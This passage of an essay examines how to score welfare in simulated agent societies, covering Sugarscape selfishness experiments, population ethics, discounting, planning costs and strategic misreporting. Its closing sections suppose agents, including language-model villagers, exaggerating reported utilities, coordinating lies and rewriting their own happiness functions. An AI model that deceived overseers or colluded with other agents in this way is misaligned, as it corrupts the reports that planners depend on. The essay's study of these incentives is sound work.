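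A program's structure does not determine which method is right. The designer could store A once and show it in two places, or store two matching sets of variables. In a deterministic world where both sets always receive the same inputs, they would stay identical, and a person watching the screen could not tell which version was running. Someone who counts every stored copy must also decide whether running the same seed twice doubles the society's welfare. Such doubling would not affect a choice between policies if the designer ran every policy equally often.

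Agents may also differ in speed. Suppose A experiences three moments in every timestep while B and C experience one each. Counting welfare by the moment gives A three times the weight, as three copies would, and makes X the winner, while counting by the timestep leaves Z ahead. The computer's speed should make no difference, because slowing the whole simulation delays every villager equally and none could notice. In a village of language-model agents, the designer would have to decide whether a moment means a turn, a call to the model or a token. Counting tokens would give the most weight to the villager that produces the most text.

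A designer might count each agent once and give all agents the same utility range, such as 0 to 1. This is the easiest choice to defend for villagers who run on identical code and represent people, and it follows Bentham's assumption that everyone has an equal capacity for happiness. Critics object to using it for mixed populations. If a designer added 1,000 simulated insects to the village, the insects' preferences would far outweigh those of villagers A, B and C, even if each insect consisted of a single variable and a threshold.

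People who believe in unequal capacities would give the insects a smaller $r$. Hierarchicalists would instead give them a smaller $m$, because they think a unit of welfare matters less in some beings even when it feels the same. Rethink Priorities considers that view very hard to defend. Tomasik, on Reducing Suffering, discusses a compromise modelled on the United States Congress, where states have equal votes in one chamber and votes in proportion to population in the other. An agent's weight would be a fixed amount for being an individual plus an amount that grows with the size of its brain. He doubts this approach because an insect and a bacterium would count almost equally unless the fixed amount were trivially small.

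### The selfishness factor

Kremer-Herman and colleagues also varied a numerical weight in a running Sugarscape society, where they gave every agent a selfishness factor, $s$. When an agent scores an action, it multiplies its own happiness by $s$ and everyone else's by $1-s$, so at 0.5 it weights all agents equally. At 0.8, it counts its own happiness four times as heavily as any one neighbour's. Unlike the weights above, the factor expresses how much an agent favours itself and does not rank one kind of agent above another.

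In the example that opened the Sugarscape discussion, the agent chose among three cells that would give it and its neighbour 6 and 1 units of sugar, 4 and 5, or 0 and 6. The agent takes the second cell whenever the factor $s$ is between 0.2 and about 0.67, so a wide range of weights leads to the same action.

Kremer-Herman and colleagues moved the factor from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on each of 500 seeds, which makes 50,500 runs. Societies did well across most of the range and failed at both ends. Kremer-Herman and Gupta, who ran the same sweep on 100 seeds, give the extinction rates:

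| Selfishness factor | Weight on oneself relative to one other agent | Societies that died out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 67% |
| 0.01 to 0.80, except 0.50 | 0.01 to 4 | 1% to 1.8% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.81 to 0.85 | 4.3 to 5.7 | 5.2% |
| 0.86 to 0.90 | 6.1 to 9 | 21% |
| 0.91 to 0.95 | 10 to 19 | 56% |
| 0.96 to 0.99 | 24 to 99 | 66.7% |
| 1 | Only oneself counts | 62% |

Purely altruistic agents die to spare others minor inconveniences. Suppose an agent would lose 50 units of happiness by starving, and its death would spare a neighbour an inconvenience of 0.4. With a factor of 0, the agent gives its own loss no weight, so it starves. With a factor of 0.01, its loss counts as 0.5 and the neighbour's gain as just under 0.4, so it eats. Agents with factors near 1 killed their neighbours and stripped the richest cells. When the factor was above 0.9, up to a fifth of all agents could die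 in a single timestep. These societies were also volatile and depended heavily on a favourable starting position.

The absence of extinctions at 0.5 is weaker evidence for equal weights than it looks. If the true extinction rate were 1.2 per cent, as it was for many nearby settings, 100 runs would still include no extinctions about 30 per cent of the time.

Kremer-Herman and colleagues also mixed utilitarians with egoists. When at least 40 per cent of the starting population was utilitarian, more than half of the societies ended with more agents than they began with. At 60 per cent, about three quarters did.

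In the 2025 version by Kremer-Herman and Jiang, agents adjust the factor themselves. At the end of each turn, an agent compares how long it could survive on its stores with the figure from the turn before. If the figure has fallen, the agent raises its selfishness by 0.01, and otherwise it lowers it by 0.01. The experiment used 200 seeds:

| Starting factor | Extinct, factor fixed | Extinct, factor adjustable |
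|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 13 |
| 1 | 89 | 26 |

Adjusting the weights rescued many of the extreme societies but harmed the balanced ones. In the violent early period, the few agents that prospered became less selfish, and the utilitarians gradually moved away from weights that had been working.

The average factor settled at about 52 per cent in societies that started as egoists and about 25 per cent in those that started as altruists. Kremer-Herman and Jiang take the first figure as a sign that egoists had reached the utilitarian balance. However, they counted extinct societies as zeros in the averages. If 26 of the 200 egoist societies contributed zeros, the survivors averaged about 60 per cent, and the same correction raises the altruists' figure to about 36 per cent. The agents seem to move away from the extremes, but they do not converge on equal weights.

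Kremer-Herman and Jiang also measured happiness as the sum of five parts: combat, family, health, friends and wealth. Fixed utilitarians scored highest, at just over 2 out of 4. But an agent loses a point whenever it fights, to represent remorse, so peaceful societies score better partly because the designers decided that killing should make agents unhappy.

None of this shows which weight is morally right. Agents that value themselves four times as highly as each neighbour survive almost as reliably as agents that value everyone equally, so we cannot use survival to choose between these two very different moral outlooks. Which weights succeed also depends on the world. Pure egoists might do well in one with plentiful sugar and no combat, but that would not make it right for them to ignore their neighbours.

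A society can also survive by neglecting agents it doesn't need. Suppose 5 of 250 agents are too old to reproduce or trade, and the others give these agents' happiness a weight of zero and take their food. The population might then grow a little faster, which would be a success by every measure of survival.

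## Scoring societies in which agents are born and die

So far, the village has had the same three inhabitants under every policy. The designer can rank policies by total or average utility and get the same order, because the average is always the total divided by three. In the original table, policy X has both the highest total (95) and the highest average (about 32). Now suppose that policy Z would also allow B and C to raise nine children, each with a utility of 9. The total under Z rises from 26 to 107, above X's 95, but the average remains about 9. To choose between X and Z, the designer has to decide whether adding more happy agents makes a society better.

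Philosophers call this subject population ethics. Its main options already disagree about a society of 100 agents who each have a happiness of 8 and a society of 300 who each have 4:

| Scoring rule | 100 agents at 8 | 300 agents at 4 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 800 | 1,200 | Larger society |
| Average | 8 | 4 | Smaller society |
| Total, counting only happiness above 3 | 500 | 300 | Smaller society |

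### Why the zero point now matters

With a fixed population, adding a constant to every agent's utility did not change which policy had the highest total. When populations differ, it can, because the constant is counted once for each agent. If the designer subtracts 2 from everyone's happiness, the totals are equal, and if the designer subtracts 3, they become 500 and 300, the same as in the last row of the table.

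A designer who uses totals therefore needs a scale whose zero marks the point where an agent's existence stops making the society better. Few of the scores discussed so far have such a zero. Rewards have an arbitrary zero, and so do utilities fitted to forced choices. Sugar has a natural zero, but every living agent holds some, so each additional agent raises total wealth even if its life is going badly. Kremer-Herman and colleagues found that total wealth in their societies followed the size of the population.

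Averages avoid this difficulty. Subtracting 3 from everyone lowers both averages by 3, and the smaller society stays ahead.

### The repugnant conclusion

A large enough population can have the highest total even if its members' lives are barely good. 81,000 agents at 0.01 each have a total of 810, while 100 agents at 8 each have a total of 800. Derek Parfit described the human version in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* and called it the repugnant conclusion. If totals are what matter, then for any population of ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

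Parfit also showed that it is hard to avoid. Adding 200 agents at 1 to the 100 agents at 8, without affecting the original 100, doesn't seem to make things worse, because the newcomers have lives worth living and nobody has lost anything. Moving everyone to 4 then looks like an improvement, because it raises the total from 1,000 to 1,200 and the average from 3.3 to 4, and it removes the inequality. These two steps each seem acceptable, but together they lead from 100 agents at 8 to 300 at 4, and similar steps lead from there to a vast population close to zero.

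The average view rules out the first step because adding the newcomers lowers the average from 8 to 3.3. But it also has unwelcome implications. Suppose a society has 50 agents at 8 and 50 at 4. Deleting the less happy half raises the average from 6 to 8, even though those agents had good lives. In a society where everyone is in agony at −10, creating more agents at −9 also raises the average.

A designer can reduce the first problem by averaging over whole lives. Suppose two agents each live for 80 timesteps, one with a utility of 8 per timestep and the other with 4. Their lifetime totals are 640 and 320, which average 480. Killing the less happy agent halfway through its life cuts its total to 160 and the average to 400, so the killing no longer raises the score. The average would still be higher, at 640, if that agent had never existed.

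In 1984, the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed a third option, critical-level utilitarianism. An additional agent raises the total only if its happiness exceeds a critical level, which is 3 in the table above. The 81,000 agents at 0.01 therefore have a large negative score. However, adding 100 agents at 2 lowers the score by 100, while adding 10 agents at −5 lowers it by only 80. If those were the only options, the designer would have to create the 10 suffering agents instead of the 100 mildly happy ones. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion. The average view leads to the same conclusion, since adding the mildly happy agents to 100 agents at 8 would lower the average to 5, while adding the suffering ones would lower it only to 6.8.

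### Arrhenius's impossibility result

Arrhenius went on to prove that no clever new formula can escape every problem of this kind. One of his strongest theorems, published in 2011, shows that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of these conditions:

1. If two societies have the same size, and everyone in one of them is equally happy and happier than anyone in the other, that society is better.
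2. Raising enough agents from barely good lives to very good ones can make up for a slight loss to one other agent.
3. Lowering one agent slightly can be acceptable if it raises enough worse-off agents to that agent's new level.
4. There is some number of miserable agents whose addition is never better than the addition of agents with good lives, however many there are and however mildly good their lives.
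5. Adding some group of very happy agents is at least as good as adding a certain number of very miserable ones together with any number of barely happy ones.

Roughly, the first four conditions lead by small steps to a conclusion like Parfit's, which the fifth rules out. The total view violates the fifth condition, while the average and critical-level views violate the fourth.

Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, arguing that people are bad at imagining very large numbers and that a life "barely worth living" may be better than it sounds. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists argued in a joint article that a theory should not count as inadequate merely because it implies the repugnant conclusion. Accepting the conclusion is reasonable for a designer who trusts the zero point, but riskier if the zero is arbitrary, because the agents just above it might have lives that are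 not worth living.

Another reply is that some populations are neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as each other. A designer might say that the critical level lies somewhere between 1 and 3. The society of 300 agents scores higher at 1, by 900 to 700, and lower at 3, by 300 to 500, so the designer would not conclude that either society is better. That may be honest, but it doesn't help a program that has to choose a policy. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels allow that A could be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. A simulation that assigns each society a single number cannot represent this, since numbers cannot be ordered in a circle.

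The philosopher Jan Narveson argued that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people. On this view, adding a happy agent does not in itself improve a society. But different policies soon lead to different agents being born. Two runs of one Sugarscape seed share their first 250 agents, who are all dead after 100 timesteps. Except for any agents born in both runs, nobody who lives later can be better off in one run than in the other, so the view is little help in scoring most of a long simulation.

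Arrhenius's proof also assumes that one can get from a very good life to a barely good one in a finite number of small steps. Some critics deny this for human lives because they think losing certain goods is never a small step. The assumption is harder to deny for agents whose happiness is stored as a number from 0 to 10 with one decimal place.

### Four decision rules in Sugarscape

Kremer-Herman and colleagues reported population size as one of the main results of their experiments. They compared the standard greedy rule with the egoist, altruist and utilitarian rules, running each on 500 seeds for 5,000 timesteps, or at least 50 generations. Each society began with 50 diseases and 250 agents in three tribes, and the agents could trade, lend, fight and reproduce.

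All four kinds of society began with mass death from starvation, disease and combat, which the researchers call the murderous period. The utilitarian societies then settled at a population more than three times as large as the others. They were still clearly larger when the researchers left out the societies that had died out. Their agents lived longer but had less wealth on average, and their death rate was slightly higher.

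The paper's summaries give different sizes for the advantage. Utilitarian societies are more than twice as likely to survive as the others according to the summary near the beginning, and more than three times as likely according to the conclusion. The survival tables from related experiments are more informative. In the table below, the 100-seed runs come from Kremer-Herman and Gupta, and the first three rows of 200-seed runs come from Kremer-Herman and Jiang. The final row comes from *A Little Bit Goes a Long Way* (Milkowski, Gupta and Kremer-Herman, 2025).

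| Decision rule | Seeds | Died out | Survived but did not grow | Grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 100 | 67% | 2% | 31% |
| Egoist | 100 | 62% | 2% | 36% |
| Utilitarian | 100 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Altruist | 200 | 41.5% | 5% | 53.5% |
| Egoist | 200 | 44.5% | 0.5% | 55% |
| Utilitarian | 200 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Standard greedy | 200 | 34.5% | 0% | 65.5% |

The utilitarian societies were 2.6 to 3 times as likely to survive as the egoist and altruist ones in the earlier runs, but only 1.7 to 1.8 times as likely in the later ones. Chance variation between random seeds can't explain a difference this large. The experiments used different releases of the program, and some settings may have changed too. The utilitarian rule did best each time, so it seems to have a reliable advantage in this world, though the size of that advantage remains uncertain.

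Average wealth was lower in the utilitarian societies because greedy agents put accumulation first, and the few who survive the murderous period have little competition. The surviving altruists tend to gather in single-tribe enclaves, where nobody can attack them and they have fewer occasions to sacrifice themselves. If wealth were a good measure of welfare, these results would be a real case of the choice between 100 agents at 8 and 300 at 4, since the utilitarian societies had higher total wealth despite the lower average.

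The death rates are more puzzling. Kremer-Herman and colleagues attribute the extra deaths to the outvoting and self-sacrifice described earlier. But in a population of constant size, the share of agents that die each timestep equals one divided by the average age at death. If agents die at 80 on average, 1.25 per cent die each timestep, and if they die at 40, 2.5 per cent do. The societies with longer lives should therefore have had lower death rates.

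The extinct societies may explain the discrepancy, because nobody can die in an empty society. If 60 per cent of the greedy societies had died out and the rest lost 2.5 per cent of their agents per timestep, the average across all of them would be 1 per cent, below the 1.25 per cent. The result also depends on which deaths are counted. Kremer-Herman and Gupta counted only deaths from starvation and combat, because they regard death from old age as a sign of success, and by that measure the more egalitarian societies had remarkably few deaths.

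### What "better" means in the survival tables

The researchers label a surviving society "better" if it ends with more agents than it started with, and "worse" otherwise. This resembles the total view with every agent's happiness set to 1. A society that grows from 250 to 300 agents with an average happiness of 4 is "better", and one that shrinks from 250 to 100 agents with an average happiness of 8 is "worse". On the average view, the labels could easily be backwards.

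The cut-off also depends on the starting population, which the designer chose. A society that settles at 240 agents is labelled "worse" if it started with 250 and "better" if it started with 200, even if it ends in the same state in both cases. The researchers do not rely on this label alone, and they say that their measures of success are not exhaustive. But they still treat a large population as a sign of success in its own right, while an advocate of the average view would treat it only as evidence that the agents had enough to eat.

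### Basic income and the value of an extinct society

Milkowski and colleagues asked whether a safety net could replace cooperation. Their agents followed the standard greedy rule, but each received a fixed amount of sugar and the same amount of spice at every timestep. The agents burned between 1 and 4 units of each resource per timestep, so an income of 4 covered all their normal needs. The researchers used 200 seeds and compared these agents with utilitarian agents that received no income.

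They also measured happiness with the five-part score described earlier, which can reach at most 4 in these experiments. When a society dies out, the researchers give it a score of 0 for every remaining timestep. The last column below removes those zeros from the final averages:

| Society | Died out, of 200 | Average happiness, extinct societies at 0 | Average happiness, survivors only |
|---|---|---|---|
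| Cooperative, no income | 2 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Greedy, no income | 69 | 1.33 | 2.03 |
| Greedy, income of 1 | 2 | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Greedy, income of 2 | 10 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| Greedy, income of 3 | 56 | 1.15 | 1.60 |
| Greedy, income of 4 | 78 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Greedy, income of 10 | 83 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

A small income makes greedy societies much happier on average if extinct societies are included as zeros. When the zeros are left out, income makes almost no difference, and the societies without it are slightly happier. Nearly all of the apparent gain in happiness therefore comes from preventing extinction, which is already reflected in the survival figures. The same is true of length of life. The average age at death was 42 in greedy societies without an income, but if 69 of the 200 societies contributed zeros, the average in the others was about 64.

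Both ways of handling extinct societies bias the average. Leaving them out makes a dangerous way of life look good, because only the luckier societies remain. A designer could reduce this bias by comparing the rules only on seeds where both societies survived. Counting an extinct society as 0 treats it like one full of agents whose lives are neither good nor bad. If the surviving societies in a harsh world had an average happiness of −1, every extinction would raise the overall average.

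On the total view, an empty society scores 0, but the designer should then multiply the average happiness of each surviving society by its population. On the average view, an empty society has no score, because it has no members to average over. An average across societies that counts empty ones as 0 and ignores population size fits neither view.

Population size changes which society scores best in this experiment. Compared with the greedy societies without an income, the cooperative societies were nearly three times as large, and the greedy societies with an income of 1 were about five times as large. If the population of a greedy society without an income counts as 1, total happiness is roughly 3 × 2.15 = 6.5 for the cooperative societies and 5 × 1.97 = 9.9 for the greedy ones with an income of 1. The greedy societies with a small income therefore have the higher total, although the cooperative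 societies have the higher average. Critical-level utilitarianism ranks the cooperative societies higher if the critical level is above about 1.7.

The high incomes failed because of disease. In greedy societies without an income, most sick agents died during the murderous period. Free food kept them alive longer and gave them time to infect their neighbours, and with an income of 10, about three quarters of the population had at least one disease. Average happiness fell partly because of these new infections, which are clearly bad. It may also have fallen simply because sick agents stayed alive, and a designer who used the average would count their survival as a loss. Although average happiness was close to zero, 109 of the 200 societies with an income of 10 ended with more agents than they started with, so they count as "better".

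### Raising the level of conflict

In another study from 2025, Kremer-Herman and Milkowski, in *A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict*, tested whether a basic income still worked when agents had more to gain from violence. An agent can attack only a poorer member of another tribe, and it always wins. It takes some of the victim's wealth, up to a limit called the loot, and the rest disappears. The researchers raised the number of tribes from three to four, which gave agents more targets, and the loot from 2 to 3. These are the numbers of societies that died out, of 200:

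| Tribes | Loot | Greedy | Greedy, income of 1 | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 103 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 157 | 117 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 177 | 151 | 0 |

Adding one unit of loot did far more damage than adding one tribe. In the hardest setting, the income saved only 26 of the 177 greedy societies (assuming it doomed none that would otherwise have survived), while all 200 cooperative societies survived. The cooperative agents could still fight and got the same rewards for it, but they fought about half as much during the first 25 timesteps because they counted the victim's loss when choosing an action.

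The survival results are strong evidence that, in this world, a small income cannot replace concern for others once agents gain from violence. The evidence on length of life is weaker, again because the researchers counted extinct societies as zeros. In the setting with four tribes and a loot of 2, the reported life expectancy was about 8 per cent lower with an income than with cooperation. But 25 of the 200 societies with an income had died out. Those zeros alone would lower the average by 12.5 per cent if agents in the surviving societies lived as long as cooperative agents. Agents in the surviving societies may therefore have lived about 5 per cent longer than cooperative ones.

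The two studies never gave the cooperative agents an income, so they don't show how well cooperation and a safety net would work together. The income was newly created rather than funded by taxes, so the greedy societies had more sugar and spice to share than the cooperative ones. Kremer-Herman and Milkowski report happiness only for the setting with four tribes and a loot of 2. For the harsher settings, they note that the surviving greedy societies were fairly small and had sharp differences in wealth.

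The happiness score also leaves out the victims of violence. A killer loses one point for remorse and the victim's family loses happiness, but the victim is dropped from the average. Suppose nine agents have a happiness of 2 and a tenth, who has no family, has 0.5. The average is 1.85. If one of the nine kills the tenth, the killer's happiness falls to 1 for that timestep, but the average rises to 1.89, and then to 2 once the remorse has passed. Total happiness falls from 18.5 to 17 and then recovers only to 18, so it reflects at least part of the loss.

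### Adding up happiness over time

A designer who has decided how to score a society at one moment must still combine the scores from different moments. Under the total view this is simple, because adding up the happiness of all living agents at every timestep gives the same result as adding up every agent's lifetime happiness. One agent that lives for 100 timesteps at happiness 4 contributes 400, and so do two agents that live one after the other for 50 timesteps each at the same level. The total therefore doesn't change if somebody kills an agent and replaces it with an equally happy newborn. The average at each timestep is also 4 in both cases. But the average lifetime happiness is 400 with one long life and 200 with two shorter ones.

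Many designers also discount later happiness. With a discount factor of 0.5 per timestep, a benefit ten timesteps away counts about a thousandth as much as the same benefit now ($0.5^{10} = 1/1024$), and all future timesteps together count as much as the present one. With a factor of 0.99, a benefit ten timesteps away keeps about 90 per cent of its weight, and one 100 timesteps away, a full Sugarscape lifetime, keeps about 37 per cent.

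Discounting can reverse the ranking of two societies. Suppose a calm society has a total happiness of 2 at every timestep, while a turbulent one has −10 for the first five timesteps and 4 from then on. If both last forever, their discounted totals are:

| Discount factor | Calm society | Turbulent society |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | −19 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 331 |

The turbulent society comes out ahead when the factor is above about 0.97.

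Kremer-Herman and colleagues use a factor of 0.5 in the happiness formula because agents are unsure what will happen later. This is a sensible reason for an agent that is still choosing an action, but not for a designer scoring a finished run, because by then every birth and death is on record. To justify using the factor, the designer would have to believe that happiness matters less merely because it comes later. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey called giving later happiness less weight "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and it is especially hard to defend in a simulation, where one timestep differs from another only by its number.

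Without discounting, the designer has to decide when to stop scoring. The calm society leads the turbulent one by 60 to 50 after 30 timesteps, but trails it by 80 to 90 after 40. Kremer-Herman and colleagues describe a similar reversal in a sample run. At timestep 75, most agents had died and the society looked likely to go extinct, but by timestep 200 it was stable and using most of the available land.

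The researchers checked whether 5,000 timesteps were enough by continuing the same 500 seeds to 50,000, and the survival results hardly changed. This is good evidence that the societies had settled down, but it doesn't show that 5,000 timesteps is the right length for adding up happiness. The period of killing lasts about 500 timesteps, which is 10 per cent of the shorter run but only 1 per cent of the longer one, so a designer could make the early deaths count for almost nothing by leaving the program running. Scoring only the final timestep ignores them completely. In the basic income study, the combat part of the happiness score was 0.00 for every kind of society at timestep 5,000 because the fighting was over by then. In many greedy societies, it had ended because one tribe had wiped out the others.

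Other simulations stop much earlier. *You Only Align Once* (2026) describes a Sugarscape with 100 agents that runs for 100 timesteps. When an agent dies, the program produces a report on its whole life and on how well it kept to its values. A designer could also add up the agent's lifetime happiness then, but many agents will still be alive when a short run ends. If agents can live for 100 timesteps and the run lasts only 100, any agent born during the run might still have life ahead of it when the run stops. In a run of 5,000 timesteps, this applies only to agents born in the last 100, or 2 per cent of the run.

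## Running the calculation and testing its verdict

So far, the designer of the village has compared known outcomes. An agent that uses the score to choose its next move has to estimate the outcomes first, and an agent that reports its own utilities may have a reason to lie. Either problem can change the winner, even after the designer has chosen a scale, a rule and a set of weights.

### What an agent can see and predict

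The agents in Kremer-Herman and colleagues' Sugarscape take turns within each timestep, in an order the program shuffles every time, so each move changes the world for the agents that move later. Suppose an agent can move east to a cell with 5 units of sugar, next to another cell with 8, or west to a cell with 7 and nothing nearby. If it halves the value of future sugar, east scores 5 + 4 = 9 and west scores 7. But a neighbour may take the 8 units first, leaving the agent with only 5. East is the better choice only if the agent has more than an even chance of reaching the 8 units first.

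Looking further ahead can reverse a decision. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe a moderator of a small social network with two extremists, two moderates and one user who connects them. Polarisation spreads along the links. The moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well, but sanctions cause resentment that fades slowly. The scores, where higher is better, depend on how many steps the moderator considers:

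| Steps ahead | Sanction the extremists only | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector too, because most of the backlash comes after that, and loses about 0.32 in the long run. A moderator who looks much further ahead but treats the extremists and the connector as a single group loses the same amount, because it can't sanction some of them and spare the rest. Kanwal and colleagues built the example to show that such reversals are possible, so it doesn't show how common they are.

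They also argue that an agent with limited computing power has to trade off how many agents and connections it considers against how far ahead it looks. In the simplest version of their model, the computation needed is the number of steps multiplied by the total number of agents and connections. The village has three agents and three connections, so looking 1,000 steps ahead takes 6,000 units of computation. In a society of 250 agents who all affect one another, there are 31,125 connections, and 6,000 units would not be enough for a single step. If each agent affected only four neighbours, there would be 500 connections, and 6,000 units would be enough for eight steps.

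### How the calculation grows

Those figures are for following a single course of events. A planner who wants the best plan may have to compare many. If each of $n$ agents has $k$ possible moves per timestep, the number of possible courses of events over $h$ timesteps is $k^{nh}$:

| Agents | Moves each | Timesteps | Possible courses of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 4,096 |
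| 3 | 4 | 5 | About 1.1 billion |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | About 35 trillion |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | About 1.2 billion billion |

Shuffling the turn order at each timestep increases the figures further. Three agents can move in six orders, so over five timesteps their figures grow by a factor of 7,776.

Even one agent can have too many combinations of actions to compare. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) considers an agent that may perform any selection of its available actions, each at most once, where the value of a selection need not be the sum of its parts. With four actions, the agent has to compare 15 selections, or 64 if the order matters. With ten actions, the numbers are 1,023 and 9,864,100. These counts assume that the agent can look up the consequences of any plan without computing them.

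Predicting the consequences is also hard. Calculating the probability of an event in an arbitrary network of causes, whether exactly or approximately, is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect any method to be fast in every case. If an agent sees only part of its world and plans for an unlimited future, no program can find the best plan in every case. However, these results concern the worst cases. When causes form a simple chain, for example, a program can calculate the probabilities quickly.

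Sugarscape agents avoid most of this work by scoring only their own next move and ignoring most of what the other agents will do in response. If an agent can reach 20 cells and each move affects 10 agents, it calculates 200 happiness scores. A society of 250 such agents calculates 50,000 scores per timestep and 250 million over 5,000 timesteps, which is manageable.

The designer can do better by running a copy of the world under each policy and observing the results. The agents can't all do the same, because every copy would contain agents making copies of their own. To stop the endless copying, the agents inside the copies would have to follow a simpler rule, and they would then behave differently from the agents they represent.

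### Acting on estimated welfare

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, ask what a planner can guarantee when it must estimate both the consequences of its actions and people's welfare. Their planner might set tax rates or public spending. For each available action, it uses a model of the world to draw sample futures, asks a sample of citizens for their utility in each one, and uses a social welfare function to combine the answers. It repeats this from each sampled future for a fixed number of steps, then takes the action with the highest estimated welfare.

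They call a policy "probably approximately aligned" if, from any starting state, it has a high probability of coming within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable welfare, with later welfare discounted by $\gamma$. They prove that such a policy exists, for any tolerance and any required probability below certainty, if the world model is accurate enough:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p) < \frac{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^4}{8\,\Delta W^2}$$

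The left side measures how far the model's probabilities $\hat p$ are from the true ones $p$, and the condition must hold for every state and action. $\Delta W$ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible discounted welfare.

To see how strict this is, suppose the designer accepts a shortfall of a tenth of that gap, and an event's true probability is 50 per cent. The model's estimate may be wrong by about 0.6 percentage points when $\gamma$ is 0.5, but by only 0.025 points when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 0.00025 points when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

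The amount of sampling does not depend on how many states the world has, so the method works in principle even if there are infinitely many. Even so, with $\gamma$ at 0.9, three possible actions and a perfect world model, the procedure in the proof requires the planner to look at least 64 steps ahead and draw more than 700 million sample futures for each estimate of immediate welfare. A procedure that needs less sampling may exist, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessarily the weakest possible. Berdoz and Wattenhofer think it unlikely that such policies could be a primary tool for social decisions.

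They therefore propose a weaker standard. A policy is "safe" if, with high probability, it avoids any action that would leave expected welfare below a chosen floor even if the best decisions followed. They show how to make any decision-maker safe, including one built on a language model, by blocking the actions that fail this test. If the world model is poor, few actions pass, and the system may not act at all.

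Both guarantees assume that the citizens and their preferences never change, which rules out births and deaths, and that citizens can judge the state of the whole society, although a Sugarscape agent sees only a few cells. The theorems cover the sum and the product but exclude maximin, because a sample can easily miss the worst-off citizen. If the planner asks 10 citizens out of 250, it has a 96 per cent chance of missing any particular one. The paper does not address whether utilities are comparable.

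Berdoz and Wattenhofer also define honest reporting but do not make it one of their conditions. If citizens exaggerate, the planner nearly maximises their reported welfare, which may be far from their actual welfare.

### Agents that exaggerate

A designer who reads each agent's happiness directly from the program doesn't need the agents to report it. Reports matter when the agents are language models answering questions, or when they learn what to tell a central planner. Shilov and colleagues mention a similar case among people, in which customers declare their own electricity needs.

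When reported utilities are simply added up, agents can easily exaggerate them, with no natural limit. In the original village, X wins with a total of 95. If B reports a utility of 90 for Z instead of 9, Z's total rises from 26 to 107 and B gets its favourite policy. A can then report 900 for X, and so on.

Range normalisation stops this contest, but it leaves room to lie about the policies in between. Z wins when everyone is honest. Suppose A reports that it likes Y as much as X:

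| Policy | A's report | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 2.07 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Policy Y now wins, and A avoids Z, the policy it likes least. Any report above about 0.93 for Y would have the same effect. B could restore Z by claiming to dislike Y as much as it dislikes X, which would cut Y's total to 1.5. The result would then depend on which agents guessed the others' lies correctly.

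This lie doesn't work under variance normalisation. If A reports Y as equal to X, the sums are 0.97 for Z and 0.82 for Y, so Z still wins. But if A swaps its scores for X and Y, pretending that Y is its favourite, Y wins by 1.34 to 1.16.

No better formula removes the problem entirely. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a theorem about choosing one of three or more options. As *Truthful approximations to range voting* (2013) states it, if a rule involves no chance, lets every option win under some set of reports, and never rewards a lie, it must be a dictatorship, which always picks one particular agent's favourite. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) notes that voters can still vote strategically when they submit scores instead of rankings.

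Letting the rule use chance helps only a little. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), Gibbard later showed that the honest and efficient rules of this kind include random dictatorships, which pick one agent at random and adopt its favourite. In the village, an equal draw would choose X a third of the time and Z two thirds of the time, and would never choose Y, even if Y were worth 0.99 to everyone.

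With only two options, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie, but it ignores how much each agent cares about the outcome. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) finds that efficiency and honesty conflict when a rule accounts for this intensity without payments, because agents have an incentive to exaggerate.

### What payments can repair

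A designer can discourage exaggeration by making agents pay for their influence. In the best-known scheme, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, the option with the highest total reported utility wins, and each agent pays the amount by which its report reduces the others' total.

Suppose the numbers in the village table are the amounts of sugar that each policy is worth to each villager. If everyone is honest, X wins. Without A, the other two would have chosen Z and received 16 units of value between them instead of 5, so A pays 11 and still comes out well ahead. B and C pay nothing because neither changes the result. Here is what happens if they exaggerate:

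| Reports | Winner | B pays | B's gain after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | X | 0 | 2 |
| B reports 90 for Z | Z | 76 | −67 |
| B and C both report 90 for Z | Z | 0 | 9 |

B loses heavily if it lies alone, because it must cover the loss it causes A and C. But if B and C both lie, neither pays anything. Z would still win if only one of them lied, so neither report changes the result. Such coordination could be a serious problem in a village where the same language model plays both characters.

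The scheme also assumes that a unit of sugar is worth the same to every villager, so it cannot help a designer find a common unit. An agent with large stores of sugar can afford to report a high value for a policy it mildly prefers, while a starving agent has nothing to pay with. The 11 units that A pays must also leave the village or go to someone whose share doesn't depend on the reports, because otherwise the villagers would have a new reason to lie.

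### Agents that change what makes them happy

An agent that can edit its own program could, instead of lying, rewrite its happiness function so that the exaggerated report becomes true. Kremer-Herman and Jiang's agents make a milder change when they adjust their own selfishness, because they alter how much weight they give to their own happiness but not what makes them happy.
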